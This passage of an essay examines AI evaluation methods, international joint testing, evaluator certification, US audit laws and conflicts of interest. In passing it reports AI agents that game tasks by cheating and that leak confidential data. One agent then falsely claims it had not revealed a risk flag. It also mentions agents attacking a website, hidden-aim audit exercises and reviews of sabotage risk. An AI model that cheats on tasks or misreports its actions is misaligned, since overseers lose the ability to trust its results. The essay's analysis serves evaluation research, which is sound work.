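- human uplift studies, which compare people who use a model with people who have only, say, an internet search;
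- assessments that need specialists to judge the work, and open-ended trials in the real world;
- the design of new tests;
- the interpretation of results.

Agent tests and uplift studies matter most for assessing severe risks. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step network attack in an agent test. An uplift study would test whether a novice could make a biological weapon with a model's help. The Network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and it plans to cover agents next.

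The guidance's most serious gap is that it doesn't cover interpretation. The hospital asked whether pharmacists could rely on the model, not what it scored. An evaluator could follow every step of the guidance and still not know how to answer that question.

### When two scores differ

Suppose two evaluators test the same model on 200 questions each, which they draw separately and at random from the same large pool. One reports 60% and the other 66%. The standard error of the difference is

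√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.66 × 0.34/200) ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 percentage points, so the gap of 6 points is about 1.25 standard errors. If the evaluators had used identical methods, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in five. They do not yet disagree. With about 500 questions each, a 6-point gap would reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold.

A common shortcut for comparing two scores is to check whether their confidence intervals overlap. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which has an interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. The warning is sensible, but overlap does not rule out a statistically significant difference. Scores of 60% and 70% on 200 questions each have overlapping intervals (53–67% and 63–76%), yet they are 2.1 standard errors apart, just above the usual threshold of about 2.

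When evaluators use the same questions, a gap between their scores cannot be due to luck in which questions each one drew. In the Network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, on the same set of school maths problems, GSM8K. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The institutes shared their code and outputs and found that they had set different length limits and extracted the final answers from the model's text in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

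On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the UK institute scored the model at 73.3, Singapore's at 77.5 and the US institute at 82.7. The institutes deliberately used different prompts. The US team asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving its prompt. The US score is the better guide to what the model can do, but the UK score may be closer to what a casual user would get. The institutes would have to agree on what the test is for before they could call any of these scores wrong.

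### The agent tests of July 2025

The Network's second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The Network then turned to agents. The main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Nine members took part, not including the United States.

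Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe how they divided the work:

| Strand | Leader | Who ran the models | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Singapore | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea | France and Kenya supplied tasks. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and Korea translated tasks and judged results |
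| Cybersecurity | United Kingdom | UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office | Canada, Kenya and Korea helped analyse the results |

In the first strand, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed a harmful task by refusing it and a harmless one by completing it safely. Depending on the language, the better agent passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the other passed 14% to 35%. Each figure comes from a single run.

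Singapore ran the main tests itself, so this arrangement did not produce rival scores from different institutes. The disagreements were over how to interpret the transcripts. Annotators disagreed about whether it was acceptable to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website was always unsafe. Some were quicker than others to mark a case as impossible to judge. The published figures also vary slightly. The better agent's pass rate in English is listed as 57.1% in Canada's contribution to the report and 60% in France's.

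UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that two language models acting as judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases. When agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators counted this as a failure, but some of the judges counted it as a pass. The judges were more lenient than the annotators in most languages, but stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Different people annotated different languages, so either the judges' standards or the annotators' may have varied between languages.

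In the cybersecurity strand, the three institutes agreed on a baseline, and then each varied different settings. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that the AI Office helped run the tests. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. McFadyen and colleagues later found that newer models benefit from larger token limits, so a rule based on the 2025 models would already understate what current ones can do.

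The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults in the test environment may have contributed to 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's.

The report itself contains an error. Its detailed results show that Model E did worse when testers raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and that Model F was unaffected, but its key findings attribute the decline to Model F. Dozens of contributors from nine members evidently missed the mistake, and UK AISI repeated it in its summary.

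In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from annotating results to designing tasks, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. They distinguish authority over the content of a test from authority over its framework, such as what counts as harm and how to score it. Supplying tasks for someone else's framework does not confirm that framework. On this evidence, the exercises show that the members can work together, but reveal little about whether ten institutes working separately would reach the same findings.

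### The same scenarios in two pipelines

A smaller exercise comes closer to an independent check. For Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios*, the Singapore and Korean institutes tested the same three agents on the same 12 office tasks, such as sending welcome emails to new staff without revealing anyone's password. They shared the scoring criteria and the judge model, but each built its own testing software. The results for the six tasks that Singapore had designed show how much this mattered:

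| Agent | Runs fully correct, Singapore's software | Runs fully correct, Korea's software |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Model C | 50.0% | 43.3% |

Model B came first in Singapore and last in Korea. Each result comes from 60 runs, so the 23-point gap between Model B's two results is about 2.6 standard errors. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though this is the largest of six such gaps, which calls for some caution. The two institutes used different tools, limits on run length and ways of simulating the user. Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software, even when both teams try to align their methods.

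Singapore and Korea agreed much more closely about safety. On these tasks, Model B handled sensitive data without fault in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's. In both countries, agents often completed a task but leaked information in the process. One agent told a customer about a confidential risk flag on their account, then reported that it had not revealed the flag.

In effect, the institutes also treated unfinished runs differently. On the six tasks that Korea designed, Singapore excluded 17 of its 180 runs because they hit a limit, while Korea had none to exclude. If Singapore had counted these runs as failures, Model C's share of fully correct runs would have fallen from 65% to 57%.

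### A gap that more data cannot close

Scoring rules can greatly change a result. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

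Evaluators can reasonably score attempts in which the model cheats in several ways. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can do honest work would count them as failures, which gives the lowest figure. Counting them as successes gives the highest, and someone might do so because the model reached the goal and finding a loophole takes skill. An evaluator could also discard them, arguing that they reveal nothing about the skill being tested, which gives a figure in between. But if the model cheats mainly on tasks it cannot do, discarding those attempts makes it look more able than it is.

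Repeating the test a thousand times would narrow the uncertainty around each of the three figures but would not bring them closer together. The evaluators who got 60% and 66% may find that they agree once they use more questions, but evaluators who score cheating differently first have to decide what they are measuring. A firm that wants to hand a week's programming to the model needs the figure for work done without cheating. A government worried about agents that break out of test environments would care more about how often the model cheats, and should ask for that rate separately. Until evaluators agree on how to score cheating, the best practice is to publish the figure under each rule.

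### Validity in psychological testing

Psychologists have argued about such questions for much longer than AI evaluators have. The American Psychological Association published technical recommendations for tests in 1954, and two educational associations published their own in 1955. The three have issued joint standards since 1966 and last revised them in 2014.

The early versions divided validity into several types. The current *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* treat it as one question: how well do evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use? A test is therefore never valid in general. A vocabulary test may support a conclusion about someone's reading and none about their fitness to fly a plane. The standards describe five sources of evidence, and each has an equivalent in AI evaluation:

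| Source of evidence | In an exam | In a test of an AI model's hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover the subject? | Do the steps resemble those of real attacks? |
| Response processes | Did candidates reason, or guess from the wording? | Did the model find the flaw, or a file with the solution? |
| Internal structure | Do questions meant to measure one skill give consistent results? | Do models that do well on one task do well on similar ones? |
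| Relations to other variables | Do high scorers get better grades later? | Do high-scoring models succeed against real networks? |
| Consequences | Do schools stop teaching what the exam omits? | Do developers train models for the test? |

Evaluators can gather the first three kinds of evidence in a laboratory, and they already collect some of it when they read transcripts. The fourth kind is the scarcest, although it bears most directly on what a test predicts. Psychologists define validity as a property of how test results are interpreted, so by their definition the Network cannot ask for construct validity and leave the interpretation for later.

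Both scholarship and legal pressure led psychologists to this position. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, an employer whose general aptitude tests had kept Black workers out of better jobs, because nobody had shown that the tests related to performance in those jobs. The ruling gave employers a legal reason to pay for validity studies, and AI companies do not yet have a comparable reason.

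Psychologists also disagree about what makes a test valid. Denny Borsboom and two co-authors argued in 2004 that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the differences in scores, and that collecting other evidence can distract from this. Their objection applies strongly to AI, because nobody has established that "reasoning" in a language model is a single ability. But psychologists with opposing views can still criticise the same test in the same terms, which AI evaluators are only beginning to do.

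### Forensic science and the cost of accepting methods too soon

Forensic examiners had much of what AI evaluators hope to build, including training, professional associations, certification and accredited laboratories. Courts had accepted their testimony for decades. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology asked for evidence that several methods of matching a mark or sample to its source gave the right answer. For methods that depended on an examiner's judgement, it looked for studies in which examiners compared samples whose source the researchers knew.

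Bite-mark analysis did worst, and examiners could not consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite. For matching bullets and cartridges to guns, the council found only one suitably designed study and considered that insufficient. Fingerprint comparison passed, but the council warned that false matches might be as frequent as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. It concluded that experience, certification, accreditation and standard protocols cannot replace evidence that a method works.

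The Justice Department and many prosecutors rejected the report, arguing that the council's criteria were too narrow and that it had disregarded a large body of other research. They were right that a method can work before anyone has tested it in the way the council wanted, as fingerprint comparison did. But juries had heard examiners testify about bite marks and fingerprints with similar confidence, and the examiners' agreement gave jurors no way to tell which method worked.

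The one good study of guns also had the scoring problem that METR would have with cheating. In 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, examiners wrongly declared a match 22 times and said 735 times that they could not tell. The error rate is 1.0% of all comparisons. Leaving out the inconclusive answers raises it to 1.5%, and counting them as errors raises it to 35%. People who test against a known truth still have to agree on a scoring rule, but everyone can see what error rate each rule produces.

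### The case for an evaluation science

Agreement on method has some value even before anyone has shown that a test is valid. The US, UK and Singapore institutes found a 6-point error because they had run the same test and could compare code. A common protocol also lets researchers accumulate results and later check them against events. But agreement on method only assures an outsider that another careful evaluator would probably get the same score. Regulators can reasonably use the Network's consensus to reject a badly run or badly reported test, but they should not treat a good score on a well-run test as proof that a model is safe.

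Weidinger and colleagues propose an evaluation science because this evidence is missing. They doubt that static benchmarks are valid and think one-off audits rarely scale. The joint exercises support their call for repeated refinement, because the institutes learned most when they investigated surprising results.

Their thermometer example may make the field's problem look easier than it is. People who disagreed about early thermometers still wanted to measure the same thing, but those who disagree about whether a hiring tool is fair may have different ideas of fairness. Hanna Wallach (also one of Weidinger's co-authors) and others argued in 2025 that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem. Under this approach, evaluators would have to state which meaning of a contested concept they have adopted before they build a test for it. This improves on the original proposal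 because critics could then challenge the definition and the test separately.

Kalkar and colleagues pose a deeper challenge by arguing that risk depends on the users and the institution. If they are right, a validated test of a model might still reveal little about the risk at a particular hospital or employer. To meet this objection, evaluators would have to study systems where people use them, which is slower and requires access they often lack. Adan and colleagues add that evaluators also need control over priorities, methods and publication. Otherwise, the institutions that own the computers will decide which questions evaluators study.

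Decisions about releasing models cannot wait years for tests to be validated, and an unvalidated test is often better than none. Evaluators can still say which of their conclusions rest on evidence about the real world and which rest on judgement.

Evaluators can also adopt the forensic council's method sooner than they can track how models behave after release. Researchers can train a model with a hidden ability or aim, then test whether evaluators who do not know about it can find it. In a small exercise of this kind that Anthropic ran in 2025, three of four teams found the hidden aim, but four teams are far too few to estimate an error rate. If the members of the Network each ran the same exercise with their own software, they would learn how often their methods miss something known to be there.

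## Training, certifying and paying AI evaluators

Most AI evaluators learned their skills on the job. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified people that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies and the evaluators those companies hire.

The size of the evaluator pool depends on who is included. Andrew Freedman counted a few dozen organisations worldwide, but Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies sell AI assurance goods or services in the UK alone, about 80 of them specialists. Many of these companies probably sell compliance software or check hiring tools and could not test whether a model can attack a network. Both figures count organisations rather than people, so a consultant who works alone counts the same as a large accounting firm.

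Newcomers probably learn the most from a job at an AI company or a government institute, because they can work on unreleased models with people who have seen many tests go wrong. They can also join a fellowship. MATS, one of the best known, pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors for a few months, and some participants work on evaluations. Others teach themselves from the International Network's guidance or the manual for Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software.

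Auditors more often take a short course. BABL AI and ForHumanity each run their own programme to train and certify AI auditors. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) used its training for privacy officers to create a course and certificate in AI governance, and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and a code of conduct. Employers have no common scale for comparing these certificates with one another or with two years of work at an AI company.

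### What practitioners wanted from certification

Groves and her co-authors work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Their 15 interviews, held between November 2024 and February 2025, were semi-structured, meaning that they prepared topics but could follow up on answers. They asked what AI assurance is for, what a professional industry of outsiders could contribute, and what would make it work well.

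Nearly all the interviewees thought some form of certification would help, mainly by letting clients recognise competent evaluators. They also saw ways it could fail. People with long experience have little reason to take an exam, so a certificate might come to mark its holder as a beginner. Clients who cannot judge an evaluator may be equally unable to judge a certificate. Someone with a general certificate might declare a system safe for a hospital without knowing how hospitals work. The public may also read too much into certificates. In a UK poll that Groves and colleagues cite, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must have a certificate before they reach the market.

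Many interviewees suggested that their own organisation should do the certifying. The named participants included the heads of ForHumanity and BABL AI, and IAPP also took part; all three organisations offer training or certificates. The interviewees' support for certification is therefore weaker evidence than their doubts about it, which go against their interests.

Most interviewees did not expect much help from regulation, since governments on both sides of the Atlantic were then cutting rules. One wanted yearly audits to become compulsory in 2027, giving the field about two years to prepare. Illinois has since passed a similar requirement that starts in 2028. Another interviewee warned that demanding requirements could leave the market to the largest firms, and said this had largely happened with audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

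Groves and colleagues therefore recommend using training and standards to show clients how assurance serves their business. This makes sense for a cancer-detection tool that misses tumours in older women, because the fault harms patients and makes the product worse. But a model that helps criminals write malware may still sell well. The researchers acknowledge that evaluators also need to look for risks that do not threaten a client's short-term success. That is harder for an evaluator who has to win each client's business.

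### Two plans for accreditation

In 2026, two groups proposed ways to accredit evaluators. Both drew on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that sets standards for the auditors of public companies and inspects their work.

| Question | Brundage and colleagues, January | Kalkar and colleagues, November |
|---|---|---|
| Whose work does the plan cover? | Auditors of the companies that build the most capable models | Evaluators of those models and of the systems that schools, employers and others build with them |
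| What must an individual show? | Basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with optional endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity | Skill in designing, running and interpreting evaluations, with periodic recertification and specialities by sector or region |
| What must an organisation show? | Staff with credentials, and good quality management | Certified staff, and competence in each category of work it takes on |
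| What can people without a credential do? | Limited tasks, such as technical analysis, within a larger audit | Little, because payment depends on certified evaluators having done the work |
| Who checks the organisations? | A nonprofit whose standards need government approval | A public or private body that does no evaluations itself |

Brundage and colleagues are more concerned about having enough auditors. They want to give extra training to graduate students and other academics, who often have the technical skills and could use the income. They would also let people who recently left an AI company do narrow technical tasks on an audit as subcontractors, but not lead it. The oversight body they propose would be a nonprofit, partly so that it could pay more than the government does. Several governments could appoint members of its board to prevent any one country from capturing it.

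Kalkar and colleagues are more worried about approving people for work they cannot do. An organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would need separate approval to test a model's hacking ability. The designation body would also re-examine some evaluations chosen at random, some with high stakes and some that drew credible complaints. It could accept the work, ask for corrections or find it materially deficient. An organisation that failed repeatedly could lose its designation.

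Their plan would make an organisation's designation depend on its staff holding certificates, but they recognise that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. They therefore propose starting with what officials can already check, such as technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant sector and written procedures, and adding requirements as researchers validate methods. For a small firm, the written procedures might be no more than detailed protocols and declarations of conflicts of interest.

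Someone would still have to write the first exam. Brundage and colleagues assign the accreditation programme to "the AI evaluation ecosystem", which in practice means the organisations whose staff would take the exam. ABET, the American nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees, also relies on peer review, but engineers had settled much of their subject before outsiders depended on ABET's approval. AI evaluation is less settled, so the founders of a programme would have more freedom to write their own habits into the exam. They could reduce that risk by having people from rival schools of thought, and from fields such as psychometrics, write part of it.

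Both groups have a stake in the outcome. Of the four people who wrote the November plan, two work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company, and two at another firm, Civitaas Insights. Two of the four also organise a testing initiative at Virginia State University that examines AI in real-world use, the kind of evaluation they say lawmakers neglect. Staff of the AI Underwriting Company and of three organisations that test advanced models (METR, Apollo Research and Transluce) helped write the January plan. The plan proposes endorsements in areas such as alignment, where organisations like theirs already have expertise.

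Both groups have a stake in the market, and each would give official standing to the skills it already has. That does not make either plan wrong, and people who do the work know best what can go wrong with it. But the points on which the groups agree despite their different interests deserve more weight. These include separating evaluators from the people who oversee them, limiting credentials to particular kinds of work, and making those credentials revocable.

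### Proficiency testing

An exam can show that evaluators know the rules without showing that they get the right answer. Many laboratories therefore undergo proficiency testing, in which an outside organisation sends them all the same sample and checks their results against its known contents. Forensic laboratories use such tests, and Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to take them too. The tests would check whether evaluators can design an evaluation, apply a method, interpret the result and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion.

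Where possible, the organiser would hide the test among an evaluator's ordinary cases, since people tend to take more care when they know someone is marking their work. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 already sets requirements for organisations that run proficiency tests.

The number of cases matters a great deal. Suppose an evaluator needs at least 18 correct answers out of 20 to pass, and has the same chance p of being right on each independent case. The chance of passing is

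P(pass) = 190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰

An evaluator who is right 95% of the time has a 92% chance of passing, and one who is right 80% of the time has a 21% chance. With ten cases and a pass mark of nine, the weaker evaluator's chance rises to 38%, while the stronger one's hardly changes.

Twenty cases are easy to arrange for a blood test but not for a full AI evaluation. AEF-1, from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, often calls for 20 business days per evaluation, so twenty evaluations would take one team 400 business days. A practical exam would have to use smaller tasks, such as finding a planted fault in a set of transcripts or spotting a conclusion that goes beyond the data.

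Such tasks would still exclude some incompetent people. They would reveal less about the hardest part of the job, working out what a test result means for the real world, because graders often don't know the right answer. Kalkar and colleagues also distinguish an evaluator's skill from the validity of the method. A bite-mark examiner could have applied the accepted technique perfectly and still accused the wrong person. In their plan, separate validation institutions would test methods, and evaluators would have to say when no reliable method exists.

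### Laws that create evaluators and laws that require them

American lawmakers have begun to act before any of this is in place. Some laws create a supply of evaluators by giving organisations an official status, and others create demand by obliging AI companies to undergo an audit. Kalkar and colleagues list the main laws and bills as they stood in October 2026:

| Law or bill | Status | Supply or demand | From when |
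|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Supply. The state's Government Operations Agency designates independent verification organisations | 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Supply. AI auditors must register with the same agency | 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Demand. Large developers of the most capable models need a yearly outside audit for catastrophic risk | 2028 |
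| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Supply, with an incentive. The state may approve up to five organisations, and companies choose whether to use them | Pilot programme |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Neither. A state commission studies whether such organisations would be useful | Study only |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Supply. The attorney general would grant voluntary licences | Not yet law |
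| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Both. Licensed organisations would audit the most capable models twice a year | Not yet law |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Both. Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess very large developers every six months | Not yet law |

Only Illinois has made audits mandatory. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the companies they audit, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, the law does not specify who designates them. Each company will presumably have to choose its own auditor and defend that choice if challenged.

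California, by contrast, will designate organisations that have the necessary expertise, independence and documented methods, but nobody has to use them. The two laws could end up working together, because a company in Illinois might hire a California-designated organisation to show that its auditor is competent. But if California makes its first designations late in 2028, the first Illinois audits may go to firms that no state has examined.

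Connecticut encourages companies to volunteer by letting those whose systems pass use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case, for example if an applicant sues over a hiring tool. Companies that expect lawsuits benefit most, but they also have a reason to pick whichever of the five approved organisations is most likely to pass their systems.

The federal draft would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, and override some state laws on AI. Brundage and colleagues see a case for some protection, because a small auditor might refuse to examine the riskiest systems if one mistake could bankrupt it. But they want any protection to depend on the auditor following good practice, and warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable. The draft's immunity appears broader than that, because it would largely protect an auditor who was careless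 but not dishonest from lawsuits by the people its mistake harmed.

New York City has already shown how a duty to be audited can outrun the methods. Its Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and specifies the measure, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed objected that the law does not account for accuracy. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group, which is the best possible result, but it would be useless for finding good employees. Other interviewees thought the law was still a step forward because it made audits normal. They may be right, but an applicant who hears that a tool passed its audit could easily think someone checked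 whether it works.

### When the company chooses its examiner

The leading AI companies currently decide whether outsiders evaluate them and which ones, and sometimes pay them. An evaluator who reports unfavorable results may lose the next contract or the next chance to examine an unreleased model. That risk can make evaluators more lenient even if no company asks them to be.

Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay it, and AAA is the highest grade. Banks that bundled mortgages into securities paid the agencies to rate them. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that did not get AAA from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the grades, which did not reflect the risk. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities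 it had rated AAA in 2006.

The US government had recognised the main rating agencies, and many investors could buy only securities that these agencies rated highly. This official status made the ratings more valuable but no more accurate. California could repeat part of this arrangement, with designated organisations competing for clients who can choose the most lenient one. Much will depend on how closely the state inspects their work.

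Another cause was that the agencies' models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. An agency with no financial interest in the result could have made the same mistake. If AI evaluators did not depend on AI companies' money, they would have one less reason to be lenient, but a poor test would still be invalid.

In 2001, the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB to inspect auditors, barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and gave the job of hiring the auditor to independent directors instead of managers. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. The PCAOB's compulsory fees on public companies and brokers fund its oversight of auditors, not the audits themselves. Brundage and colleagues note that the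 sector has continued to struggle with conflicts of interest.

AEF-1 adopts some of these safeguards. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, and their pay may not depend on the result. Anyone who directly owns shares in the company, or has a close relative who does, should stay out of the evaluation. The September 2026 letter from researchers and evaluators also supported standards for independent evaluators. The agreement behind these rules is narrower than it looks, because at least four people helped write both AEF-1 and the January accreditation plan, which cites AEF-1 repeatedly.

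Some of the rules for financial auditors are hard to apply to AI evaluators. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from the six companies that signed the White House accord would get about 17% from each. To stay below 10%, it would need at least 11 equal clients, which is more than the number of leading AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that evaluators could also work for other kinds of client.

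### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked the online AI library Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring independent evaluators inside their companies. According to Kalkar and colleagues, these embedded evaluators would have "employee-like" privileges and see models before release. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. The White House accord followed later that month, but its commitment to outside auditors or evaluators is voluntary.

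The main argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is access. SecureBio had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, and someone inside the company would not have to start from nothing each time. An AI company also has many more models than the public sees, including earlier checkpoints, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of the best-known product may miss a riskier one. Even that product can change within days if engineers loosen a filter or connect a new tool, and an evaluator in the building is more likely to notice the change.

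They propose four assurance levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where auditors can rule out serious deception. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first audits at the lowest level. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and embedded auditors are one suggested way to reach them.

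The case against embedding evaluators is that the company may still control which questions they ask, what they see and what they publish. By October 2026, companies and evaluators were already in dispute over publication. Anthropic said it would provide "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", a phrase Kalkar and colleagues consider vague. They argue that embedding could make evaluation on the companies' terms seem normal, and narrow its purpose to the questions developers want answered.

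Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may come to share their point of view. Miranda Bogen and her co-authors worry that the two groups are already too close, and daily contact is likely to bring them closer. The IMF's economists became reluctant to challenge central banks even though they didn't work inside them. Accenture has another potential conflict, because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Kalkar and colleagues propose a rule that would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to a company they evaluate.

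Supporters of embedding can point to US nuclear plants and the largest US banks, where inspectors work on site. But these inspectors answer to a public regulator, which appoints them and can act on what they find. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant. These examples support having evaluators inside AI companies, but not letting the companies select them.

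Both accreditation plans include measures to keep a company from benefiting by withholding information. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Evaluators could also publish a short statement of what they tested, the overall result and its limits. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, so trade secrets would not be a reason to publish nothing. An embedded evaluator with these rights would be far more independent than one whose contract lets the company approve every sentence.

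### Who else could choose and pay

A levy collects money from companies, a pooled fund holds it, and assignment determines who evaluates each company. A government could adopt one without the others. Taking away companies' choice of evaluator matters more than redirecting the payment, because if companies could still pick from a list, evaluators paid by a fund would still want to please the companies that might pick them.

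| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Existing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The company | Credit ratings before 2008 | The company can favour lenient evaluators |
| Review ordered by a regulator | The regulator or the company | "Skilled person" reviews by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority | It often starts only after a regulator has concerns |
| Voluntary trust | Trustees, if the company gives them that power | Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about its social networks | The company may stop contributing |
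| Compulsory levy with assignment | A committee that the companies do not control | The PCAOB's fees, though these pay only for oversight | It needs a law, and the committee becomes powerful |
| Review by the state | Nobody, because a public agency does the work | US drug approval, which companies' fees help to fund | The agency has to recruit scarce experts |

Kalkar and colleagues favour the compulsory levy. Companies would pay in advance, and those whose systems are likely to require more work would pay more. A fund administrator, separate from the people who designate evaluators, would invite organisations to submit a plan for each evaluation. A committee would check the applicants' competence, security and conflicts of interest before comparing prices. The company being evaluated could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict, but could not choose a replacement.

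The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, such as collecting the data and delivering the report. It would not need to see the findings, so it could not pay them more for a favourable result or for finding extra faults. The fund would also set money aside to repeat evaluations, respond to incidents, train people and help new organisations enter the field.

The best evidence for such a scheme comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a different system on a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely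 that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much the assignment mattered compared with the repeat measurements. The repeat measurements worked because a second team could put an instrument in the same chimney and check whether the first had reported honestly. Two honest AI evaluators, however, may get different results because they chose different prompts or scoring rules. A fund could reduce favouritism right away, but careless or dishonest work will be harder to catch until evaluators agree on how to repeat a test.

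If its members all thought alike, a central committee could also send every evaluation to organisations that shared their view of the risks, a problem the present market does not have. Fixed terms and rotation among qualified organisations, both part of the November plan, would help, as would reserving some of the work for evaluators who use a different approach from the first team.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than design. In 2010 the US Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a board would assign agencies to rate complex securities. The commission reported in 2012 but never set up the system, even though the financial crisis had made the problem obvious. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on new ways of paying AI auditors by the end of 2026, but no enacted state law is known to include a compulsory fund.

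Illinois could still improve its audit system before the first audits by letting someone other than the audited company choose among competent auditors. Companies could voluntarily publish their contracts with evaluators, as OpenAI has done in excerpts, and give up the right to veto findings. Readers could then see how many days the evaluators had, what the company kept from them, and who decided what they could say.

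## How standards bodies reach consensus on AI

Anyone who certifies AI evaluators or AI companies needs a document to check them against, and standards bodies write most of these documents. The best-known standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private organisations whose members are national bodies such as the British Standards Institution.

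ISO and IEC say their standards rest on consensus, but by consensus they mean the outcome of a procedure, not agreement among nearly all competent experts. A committee can properly declare consensus on a draft that some members think is wrong and most experts in the field have never read.

### Who weighs the objections

The joint Directives of ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure. The new edition replaced several separate sets of rules on 5 October, as ISO (2026) announced in May. The Directives define consensus as general agreement in which no important part of the interests concerned sustains opposition on a substantial issue. Agreement need not be unanimous, but the committee must have tried to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

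Objectors must state their view at a minuted meeting and maintain it. The committee's leaders then decide, case by case, whether the objectors represent an important part of the interests concerned. If they do, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they can go ahead if that fails. The Directives say that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", though objectors can appeal.

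Suppose a committee is drafting a standard for tests of AI agents, and psychometricians from two countries object that nobody knows what the tests predict. The rules would allow the chair either to treat them as an important interest and hold more meetings, or to record the objection and move on.

### From proposal to publication

A draft normally passes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
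|---|---|---|
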